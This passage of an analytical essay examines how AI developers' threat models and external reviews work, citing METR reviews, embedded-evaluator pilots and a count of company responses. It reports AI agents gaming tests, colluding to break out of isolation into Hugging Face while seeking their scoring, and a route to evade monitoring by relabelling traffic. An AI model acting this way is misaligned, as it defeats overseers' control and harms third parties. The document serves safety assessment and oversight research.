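By February 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it had cut its list from nine pathways to eight. It dropped the one in which a model leaks secrets to damage Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had called this pathway the furthest from direct catastrophic harm, which may well be a good reason to drop it, and METR accepted the shorter list. But Anthropic had also said this was the pathway it was least able to rule out.

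METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, identified a missing scenario. Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to use inside the company. METR thought that misaligned behaviour might spread among copies of the model outside Anthropic and then reach those inside, and wrote that this threat seemed "assumed away without being reasoned about". METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, received a revised report six days later, and then dropped this objection along with seven others.

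The exchange took about three weeks and included more than two dozen questions. That is much faster than the twelve-week hand-off imagined earlier, but METR was reviewing a finished threat model, not writing one.

METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. The cheating was far from catastrophic, but it made METR doubt that Anthropic's tests would catch all of the more serious behaviour. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests, but it still agreed that the overall risk was very low.

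#### Automated research

In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for now. METR objected that AI could greatly speed up progress well before then. Even if a test ruled out full automation, AI systems might still do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the overall direction.

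Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Three employees initially thought this likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with all five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

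A bigger problem was that the lowest probability the survey offered employees was "less than 50 per cent". Someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent had to pick the same answer as someone who thought it was zero, so even 16 sincere answers of this kind couldn't show that the risk was very low.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In March, it had also relied partly on public use. Reviewers won't have evidence from public use when they judge a model before its release, or one that a company uses only internally. Without it, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some of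 the same faults as critical.

#### Sorting the faults

The table sorts METR's main findings from the three reviews. None of them changed Anthropic's conclusion. "Open" means METR still raised the issue in the final version of its review.

| Review | Fault | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic understated the possible effect of training on the model's written reasoning | Weak evidence | Anthropic corrected it |
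| October 2025 | A model might hide bad goals without writing down any reasoning about them | Weak reasoning | Open |
| October 2025 | The model might have recognised tests as tests | Weak evidence | Open |
| October 2025 | Anthropic didn't explain how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage | Weak evidence | Open |
| October 2025 | A model might steer safety research in a bad direction, as well as doing it badly | Missing scenario | Open |
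| March 2026 | Misaligned behaviour might spread outside the company and then reach it | Missing scenario | Anthropic revised its report |
| March 2026 | Anthropic didn't state that its argument assumed no other major developer used Claude at scale | Weak reasoning | Open |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's tests might have missed serious misbehaviour | Weak evidence | Open |
| May 2026 | AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it | Missing scenario | Open |
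| May 2026 | Anthropic gave no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early sign of danger in other fields | Weak reasoning | Open |
| May 2026 | The staff survey couldn't show that the risk was very low | Weak evidence | Open |
| May 2026 | Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Weak evidence | METR expected a correction |

Only three of METR's twelve objections are about missing scenarios, and METR rated two of those as minor. Anthropic's lists may be fairly complete, but this small number is only weak evidence of that. METR was mostly checking Anthropic's claims, and it graded its objections under "analytical rigor" and "adequacy of information", with no separate heading for missing scenarios. The fault-tree experiments also suggest that people who start from somebody else's list notice only some of what it leaves out.

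According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August. It also retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after discovering that one of its safeguards had had a gap for eleven months.

Anthropic had already listed the threat and believed it had a working defence, so the problem with the weapons rating was weak evidence. METR hadn't reviewed the February report's sections on these weapons. A second threat model probably wouldn't have revealed the gap unless its author had also asked for proof that the safeguard was working.

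### One outside threat model for four companies

METR itself chose the threat to assess in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR also ran tests and drew on public research. It organised the evidence around whether agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try and an opportunity to succeed. It then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, it wrote a public report on all four.

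METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Anthropic had listed rogue deployments inside the company as a threat since 2025. In March, METR agreed that this pathway added little to the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6. That is compatible with its conclusion in May, because a small rogue deployment that staff can shut down is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But someone who read only that the risk of catastrophe was very low might be surprised that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment at all. Choosing the question allowed METR to report this.

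The pilot assessed the danger from the companies' agents, not the quality of the companies' threat models, so its overall conclusion can't show whether any company had missed a scenario. In return for access, METR also accepted some limits on what it could publish.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing their hacking abilities. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

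OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework two months earlier. Two of the framework's four risk categories, cyber offence and loss of control, seem broad enough to include agents attacking another company. But a company could list "loss of control" without considering what its agents might do to somebody else's computers during a test.

Such an omission is plausible for two reasons. The break-in appears to have fallen far short of the framework's thresholds for catastrophic harm. The framework also treats testing as a way to learn about danger before deployment, but these agents did harm during the test.

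Still, the framework doesn't prove that OpenAI had missed the scenario. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents during the hacking test, so it had presumably considered that they might attack something real. If so, its main fault was trusting, on weak evidence, a barrier that didn't hold. It might also have missed a scenario, for example if its staff had imagined one agent getting out but not hundreds cooperating. The public documents don't settle this.

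Two months before the break-in, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* warned about agents inside AI companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI's staff had started the agents involved in the break-in but hadn't authorized them to attack Hugging Face, so it's unclear whether the incident counts as a rogue deployment under METR's definition. It would be an overstatement to say that METR predicted it.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October, says that the company now monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra and every run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. That same month, METR reported on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring, which found that the company wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs when testing began. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the change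 was a response to the break-in and how much to the testers.

OpenAI now monitors for harm during training and testing, before it has decided whether to release a model. It could have made this change to its mitigations without rewriting any of its threat scenarios, and the new monitoring rules don't show whether it also revised its estimate of the remaining risk.

California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case goes far enough for OpenAI to disclose its internal threat models, they may show whether anyone there foresaw the attack.

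## How much a second, independent threat model adds

METR and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had mostly read the company's own list of threats before they started, so their reviews are a poor guide to what an outsider would add without seeing that list first. The invented example with ten scenarios gives a rough idea.

On average, the planner lists 7.5 of the ten scenarios and the outsider lists 6. If neither has seen the other's work, the outsider finds 60 per cent of the planner's scenarios, so 4.5 appear on both lists. The combined list has 7.5 + 6 − 4.5 = 9 scenarios. It includes about 2.3 of the three that the plan doesn't stop, while the planner's list alone includes 1.2. Reported coverage falls from 84 per cent to about 75 per cent, closer to the true figure of 70.

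The overlap also lets them estimate how many scenarios both of them missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some deer, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If most of the second batch have marks, there probably aren't many other deer in the forest. For two threat models, the formula is:

total = (length of first list × length of second list) ÷ number of scenarios on both

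Here that is 7.5 × 6 ÷ 4.5 = 10. The authors have found nine, so one is still missing.

The formula works because we can use the planner's list to measure how thorough the outsider is. The outsider found 4.5 of the planner's 7.5 scenarios, or 60 per cent. If the outsider finds the same share of all scenarios, their six are 60 per cent of the total, so there are ten in total. The planner's bias doesn't distort this estimate as long as the outsider is equally likely to find every scenario.

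### When both authors have the same blind spot

Suppose the company instead asks an engineer from another team who has the same training and habits as the planner. This engineer also has a 0.9 probability of listing each scenario that the plan stops and a 0.4 probability of listing each of the others. Each of them lists 7.5 scenarios on average, and an average of 6.15 appear on both lists (7 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.4²). Together they list an average of 8.85 scenarios, so they miss 1.15.

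The formula gives a total of 7.5 × 7.5 ÷ 6.15, or about 9.1 scenarios, which implies that only 0.3 are missing. The engineer found 82 per cent of the planner's list but only 75 per cent of all the scenarios, because the planner's list is mostly scenarios they both find easy. Almost all the missing scenarios are ones the plan doesn't stop.

The engineer is still useful, since the two lists together contain, on average, 1.9 of the three unstopped scenarios. But the company might tell its board that two people working separately had found nearly everything, and the board couldn't tell from the numbers that this was wrong.

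Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, ran into the same problem when using capture-recapture to count AI agents' actions that were missing from every log. In one simulation, two logs lost extra records of the actions that a third log couldn't record. The method's range should have contained the true count 95 per cent of the time, but with a fifth more loss it did so only 19 per cent of the time. The ranges were barely wider than before, so their width didn't reveal the error.

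Authors with very different backgrounds can cause the opposite error. A network engineer and a personnel specialist might list few of the same scenarios, and the formula would then overestimate the total. Overestimating is safer, because it mostly leads the company to search for threats that don't exist.

### What the formula assumes

The two authors have to describe the same system at the same level of detail. If the planner writes "a hacker breaks in" and the outsider lists an unpatched server and a supplier's software as separate entries, somebody has to decide whether to count one scenario or two.

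The two authors also can't be in contact before they finish. An outsider who has read the company's list may repeat it, which inflates the overlap, or deliberately look elsewhere, which shrinks it. The formula therefore wouldn't have worked for the Google DeepMind reviewers' own scenarios. Two authors who start from the same public catalogue of attacks have a similar problem, even if they never meet.

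At least one author must be equally likely to find every scenario, and this condition is the hardest to meet because some threats are easier to think of than others.

Even when all these conditions hold, short lists make the estimate very noisy. Suppose there are exactly ten scenarios, the planner lists eight and the outsider lists six at random:

| Scenarios on both lists | How often this happens | Found by at least one author | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Really missing |
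|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 53% | 9 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 6 | 13% | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The estimated number of missing scenarios is lowest when the authors have missed the most, because a larger overlap lowers the estimate but also means that the two lists cover fewer different scenarios. If there were 100 scenarios and the lists contained 75 and 60 of them, the estimated total would be between about 96 and 105 roughly three quarters of the time. Many AI threat models are much shorter than these lists.

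### Software inspectors

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that researchers introduced capture-recapture to software inspections in 1992. Several inspectors read a document separately, and the overlap between the defects they report helps the team decide whether to inspect it again.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, a 1990s paper by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, tested the method on documents whose defects were already known. Professionals at a NASA centre had inspected requirements for satellite software, a cash machine and a parking garage. The cash machine document had 17 pages and 29 defects. The researchers estimated the number of defects using different combinations of inspectors and compared each estimate with the true number.

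The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough to recommend, and with three, even the best one was typically off by more than 27 per cent. With four or more, methods that allowed for some defects being harder to find were typically off by 5 to 16 per cent. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimation in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, which they attributed to software work not fully meeting the method's assumptions.

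That's discouraging for a company with two threat models, but a rough estimate can be good enough for deciding whether to keep looking. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a document with 30 defects, of which the inspectors find 20. The team will accept the document if the inspectors have found at least 57 per cent of the defects. Even if the method estimates the total at only 24, the team still correctly accepts the document.

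They then simulated 48,000 inspections of documents with 30 defects, varying the skill of the two inspectors and the difficulty of the defects. The best method, a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers, led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice.

A company could use its two threat models in the same way. If the estimate implies many scenarios are missing, a third author is worth bringing in. A low estimate shouldn't count for much in a safety case, though, because when these estimates are wrong, they are usually too low. Missing one serious threat can also matter far more than missing one ordinary defect.

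### Seven assessments of one ammonia plant

The best example of several teams assessing the same dangerous system is ASSURANCE, a project in which seven European teams analysed the risks of one ammonia storage site between 1998 and 2001. The teams came from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and Britain's safety regulator. All received the same documents and could visit the site, but each identified hazards in its own way.

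*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the seven teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but that every team identified the most important hazardous events. This is probably the best evidence here against commissioning a second threat model, because it suggests the second list may add very little.

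But ammonia storage was a familiar technology, with decades of accident records. Nobody had a complete list of the plant's hazards, so the comparison wouldn't have revealed a danger that all seven teams missed. People who write threat models for AI have much less experience to draw on, so they are less likely to have good reasons for agreeing on the main dangers.

The teams disagreed far more about probabilities. Six of them estimated how often the connection between an ammonia truck and its unloading arm would break. One estimated about once in 270 years, and another about once in seven million years.

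The teams disagreed partly because they described the same scenarios differently. For a major leak from one pipe, they analysed pipe lengths ranging from 10 metres to a kilometre. For the "catastrophic rupture" of a refrigerated tank, some assumed that the whole contents would escape into the air at once, others that an outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one considered damage to part of the roof.

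The organisers then had the teams recalculate using the same pipe lengths and operating conditions. Most ranges narrowed to a factor of 10 to 100, but the estimates for the truck connection still differed by a factor of about 14,000. The teams that estimated probabilities mostly agreed on which scenarios were most and least likely, even when their numbers were far apart.

A second threat model can be useful even if it contains no new scenarios. The stolen-weights company reported a risk of 0.8 per cent a year against a limit of 1 per cent. If a second author estimated the risk from the same four routes at 8 per cent a year, the board would learn that its decision depended on whose guess it used.

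### Programmers who made the same mistakes

The ASSURANCE teams could compare their answers only with each other's, but a well-known software experiment had a correct answer to check against. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote, assuming that different people will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nancy Leveson is also the critic of safety cases whose views on confirmation bias were discussed earlier.

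Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program had to examine radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million test cases.

Each program was very reliable, and six never failed. If the others had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

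About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared ones appeared at both universities. One task was to check whether three points lay on a straight line. This has two cases, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one student forgot the same case. The program by the student with the most experience of this kind of software contained several shared faults.

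Forgetting a case is similar to leaving a scenario out of a threat model. These students had no defences to protect and had never seen each other's work, yet some of them still forgot the same case. Separate authorship deals with shared interests, but separate authors can still find the same part of a problem difficult.

The experiment used one small program, mostly written by people with little professional experience. Supporters of the voting technique criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson concluded only that extra versions might help less than the theory predicted, not that they were useless.

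Combining threat models should also work better than voting. Two programs with the same fault can outvote a correct one, but a combined list includes a scenario even if only one author thinks of it. Even on the tests that the most programs failed in this experiment, 19 of the 27 gave the right answer. The combined list is longer and may contain impossible threats, so somebody has to sort through it.

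### AI models as second authors

A company could have several AI models write threat models for much less than it would pay an outside team. Whether this helps depends on how often those threat models omit the same threats.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile defence experiment with AI models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs from different companies failed on exactly the same tests. A common mistake was to draw the wrong circle around three points.

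Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, but this is weaker evidence for using several models than it appears. One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and voting easily removes a mistake that only one program makes. Voting did little about the mistake that many of the programs shared, and nearly a third of the groups still failed on some tests, averaging about 416 failures each.

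Models also make similar mistakes in tasks closer to threat modelling. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Asking all three was only slightly more informative than asking one.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones might differ more, but there is some reason to expect the opposite. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or a base architecture. If the engineers used their company's AI to draft the first threat model, asking the same AI for a second would be especially unwise.

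A different kind of tool may add more than another AI model. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI reviewers with the security company Snyk's own rule-based scanner. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the cases of code injection that the scanner reported, but none of its cases of insecure data transmission. The scanner's perfect score is meaningless because Snyk used its findings as the answer key, but the comparison does show that the model had gaps a simpler tool could fill.

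None of these studies had AI models write threat models, so they don't show that AI models make bad second authors. Even if they do, they are cheap enough to use as extra authors. But a company shouldn't treat agreement among five AI models as agreement among five independent experts.

### A trial for developers

An AI developer could find out fairly directly what a second author adds. It would choose one system and one harm, such as theft of the weights from a new model, and run the trial before fixing the mitigations:

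1. **Agree on the format.** Both authors use the same definition of the harm and the same description of the system. Each entry states who acts, what route they take and what has to be true for them to succeed.
2. **Write separately.** The engineers and the outsider get the same access to documents and staff. The outsider doesn't see the engineers' list or their plans for mitigations. Both hand their dated lists to a third person.
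3. **Finish the plan.** The engineers design the mitigations from their own list. The third person keeps the outsider's list back until the plan is ready, but reveals any threat that needs immediate action.
4. **Match the entries.** Two judges who wrote neither list decide separately which entries describe the same scenario and which are realistic. They don't know who wrote each entry, and they record where they disagree.
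5. **Count the gaps.** The judges count the realistic scenarios that only the outsider found and that the plan doesn't stop.

With the invented probabilities, the outsider would find about 1.1 such scenarios on average, and a second company engineer with the planner's blind spot would find about 0.7. Any additional person will probably find something, so the developer should also ask a second internal team to write a list in the same amount of time for comparison. It could then give the first list to a challenger and see whether that person finds the same gaps with less work.

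The choice of outsider matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's membership and instructions can affect which risks it covers, and the same is probably true of threat-model authors. The developer could first try the outsider on an older system whose problems it knows about but hasn't published. This resembles an old technique in which software testers plant defects and see how many an inspector finds. Briand and colleagues mention the objection that planted defects are easier to find than real ones. Using real past problems would partly avoid this, although problems already discovered may also be easier to find.

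One trial can improve a safety case, but it can't settle who should write threat models. On the invented figures, researchers would need around 50 systems to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the outsider and the second engineer. Several developers would have to pool their results, and they could avoid helping attackers by publishing the counts but not the scenarios.

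A new scenario may also affect more than the plan for one system. In its assessment of NVIDIA, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends modelling other affected risks again when a new risk pathway is discovered. If the outsider finds that a dishonest employee can copy the weights, for example, the company should also check whether that employee could switch off the model's monitoring.

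## Whether outside authors stay independent and whether companies act on their findings

An outsider who realizes that a dishonest employee could steal a company's model weights helps only if the company then changes who can copy them. But the company might have picked an outsider who rarely makes trouble or who needs another contract next year. It might also withhold the access records that would reveal the problem, cut the threat from the published report, or thank the outsider and do nothing.

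Independence therefore depends on who chooses the outsiders, who pays them, what they can see and what they can publish. The company must also have a duty to respond, because an outsider can be completely independent and still have no effect. These conditions are easier to meet on paper than in practice, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft showed.

### Nimrod's independent adviser

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had come into contact with something very hot, in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and the crew couldn't reach.

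*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* lists three organisations that worked on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod wrote the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems, the ministry's team and QinetiQ all failed in their work on the safety case, which Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and didn't tell the ministry how much work remained. One of the unfinished entries was the risk of fire around a hot-air duct, the probable source of the heat that set the Nimrod aircraft XV230 alight. The ministry's team didn't check BAE's reports properly and later rated this hazard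 as tolerable. QinetiQ hadn't read the reports but supported signing off BAE's work.

BAE had listed the hazard of a fire there, although his statement that the safety case "missed the key dangers" could give the impression that nobody had thought of it. A second threat model would probably have listed the same hazard, and the ministry might have rated it as tolerable both times. Somebody needed to read the entry, notice that the analysis was unfinished and refuse to sign the safety case until BAE had finished the analysis.

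QinetiQ was separate enough from BAE that it would have met even the strictest minimum in IEC 61508, which calls for an assessor from another organisation, but it didn't do the checking. Many of the people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought that a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

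Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists Haddon-Cave's six principles for a better safety case, one of which is that it should be home-grown. He wanted the people who operated and maintained an aircraft to own the argument, instead of buying a thick document from a contractor. He also wanted a stronger outside check. That December, Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in *Nimrod Review* that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. These included an independent Military Airworthiness Authority and a system of "duty holders", named people who answer personally for the safety of the aircraft they operate.

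This is close to having one author and an independent challenger, except that the challenger is a regulator with real authority. An outside reviewer's name on an AI company's safety case means little unless readers also know what the reviewer read and tested.

### Choosing and paying the outsider

Anthropic has fairly specific rules about who can externally review its Risk Reports. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, and should know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to accept its training. They also need reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies.

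A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither can the individual reviewers or anyone above them in the organisation, and these people also can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve it.

These rules are sensible, but the word "entirely" means that an evaluator that gets nine tenths of its income from AI companies could still qualify. The minimum requirements also don't cover friendship or past employment, although they would exclude a former employee who had kept shares. Stricter rules might leave Anthropic with very few qualified reviewers, since many people who understand these risks have worked at an AI company or know people who work at one.

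Refusing payment removes one source of pressure. METR doesn't accept payment for this kind of work, and the research nonprofit Transluce won't accept any for its current project at OpenAI. But both still need access, which only the companies can provide. An evaluator that falls out with several companies may have nothing left to evaluate, whereas a company can invite another evaluator.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that companies may commission one-off reviews mainly when they expect good results. A fixed schedule would avoid this, and so would letting someone outside management request a review, as Anthropic's trust can.

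### What METR accepted in its pilot

METR has been open about how its relationships with companies affected its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any company could silently leave the pilot until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR accepted this condition and acknowledged that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

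An industry can look safer than it is if companies withdraw from an assessment and the report doesn't disclose it. Suppose an evaluator assesses 30 companies, ten have serious problems, and five of those ten withdraw before publication. Readers would see serious problems at five of 25 companies, or 20 per cent, when the true rate is 33 per cent. METR's report covered four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out.

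The four companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It needed a fairly strong reason to object to a redaction, partly because it wanted to keep good working relationships, which was also part of why it had offered the silent exit.

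This kind of pressure is probably more common than bribery. For each redaction, METR's staff had to decide whether the detail was worth an argument with people they hoped to work with again. They didn't need to change any conclusions. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures, and it may well be right, but readers can't check the details it agreed to leave out.

In one important respect, the pilot improved on some earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval. This time, companies had approval over the release of their own information but not over the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, for accuracy or to add information.

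The improvement didn't extend to all of METR's later work. In October, Anthropic could still have vetoed METR's review of the misalignment section of its August report. An evaluator that has to negotiate a right for each project can lose it in the next contract, so the terms that protect independence would be more secure in a published standard or in law.

### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

Published safety cases leave out much of what an outside author would need to know. For example, METR found a vulnerability during three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming agent, so an agent could avoid the monitoring entirely by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. An outsider with only the public documents could have written that an agent might evade monitoring, but could not have explained how. Charnock and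 colleagues use this vulnerability to argue for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company with much the same access as its own risk staff.

Outsiders may also need to be present early in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, because they arose much earlier.

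In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to host embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first phase with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
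|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
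| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no published results about internal-only models |

These outside organisations are serious and have substantial access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to at least one unreleased model, to the models' raw written reasoning, and to many records from earlier training and testing. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI approved or refused.

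But Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns because they will see valuable secrets. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

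The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to accept. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, and the public has no way to learn about models it can't use except through published results. The board committee will see the results, which is better than nobody seeing them, but it lacks the range of expertise of outside scientists.

#### Talking to employees

The most contentious restrictions concern conversations with staff. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that colleagues regularly copy weights to portable drives. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

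A company has some reason to want this rule, because a remark over lunch may be wrong, out of date or unrelated to the assessment. But such remarks are often the quickest way to find a gap, and the rule gives OpenAI some control over them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

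Von Arx thinks employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing." The same reasoning supports joint authorship. Wilkinson wanted oil workers to help with safety cases because they knew what really happened on the platform. An outsider can learn some of this from workers, but only if they can speak freely. Employees may not start a conversation if they know management will hear about it.

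OpenAI told NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that it will share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who wrote the company's principles for assessors, said assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive models and research tools.

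Starting small is a reasonable way to run a pilot, but Altman had promised something bigger, and the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) says the assessments don't meet that commitment, though he is glad they are happening and calls the partners credible. Transluce agrees that its own access is not "employee-like" and plans a fuller assessment with OpenAI in early 2027.

Apollo is the most critical of the four. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, but it went ahead after securing the right to explain the pilot's limits publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right an essential part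 of the agreement. Apollo's willingness to criticise its host within weeks is a good sign for its independence, though it is less clear whether OpenAI will invite it back.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Wackenhut's mock attackers showed that a contractor with a double role isn't necessarily a bad assessor, but somebody else should choose the targets and watch the assessment.

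None of the four organisations is writing a general threat model for OpenAI. Apollo has four claims to test, including one about whether training rewarded a model for undermining its safeguards. METR comes closest to being a second author because it can decide what to look for, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected.

### How often companies publicly respond

Even good access has limited use if companies ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the first large count in this debate. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced AI models.

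Most of these findings weren't warnings about a particular company's product. Casper and his co-authors narrowed them down to 211 unfavourable test results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They then looked for a specific and proportionate public response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

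They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent.

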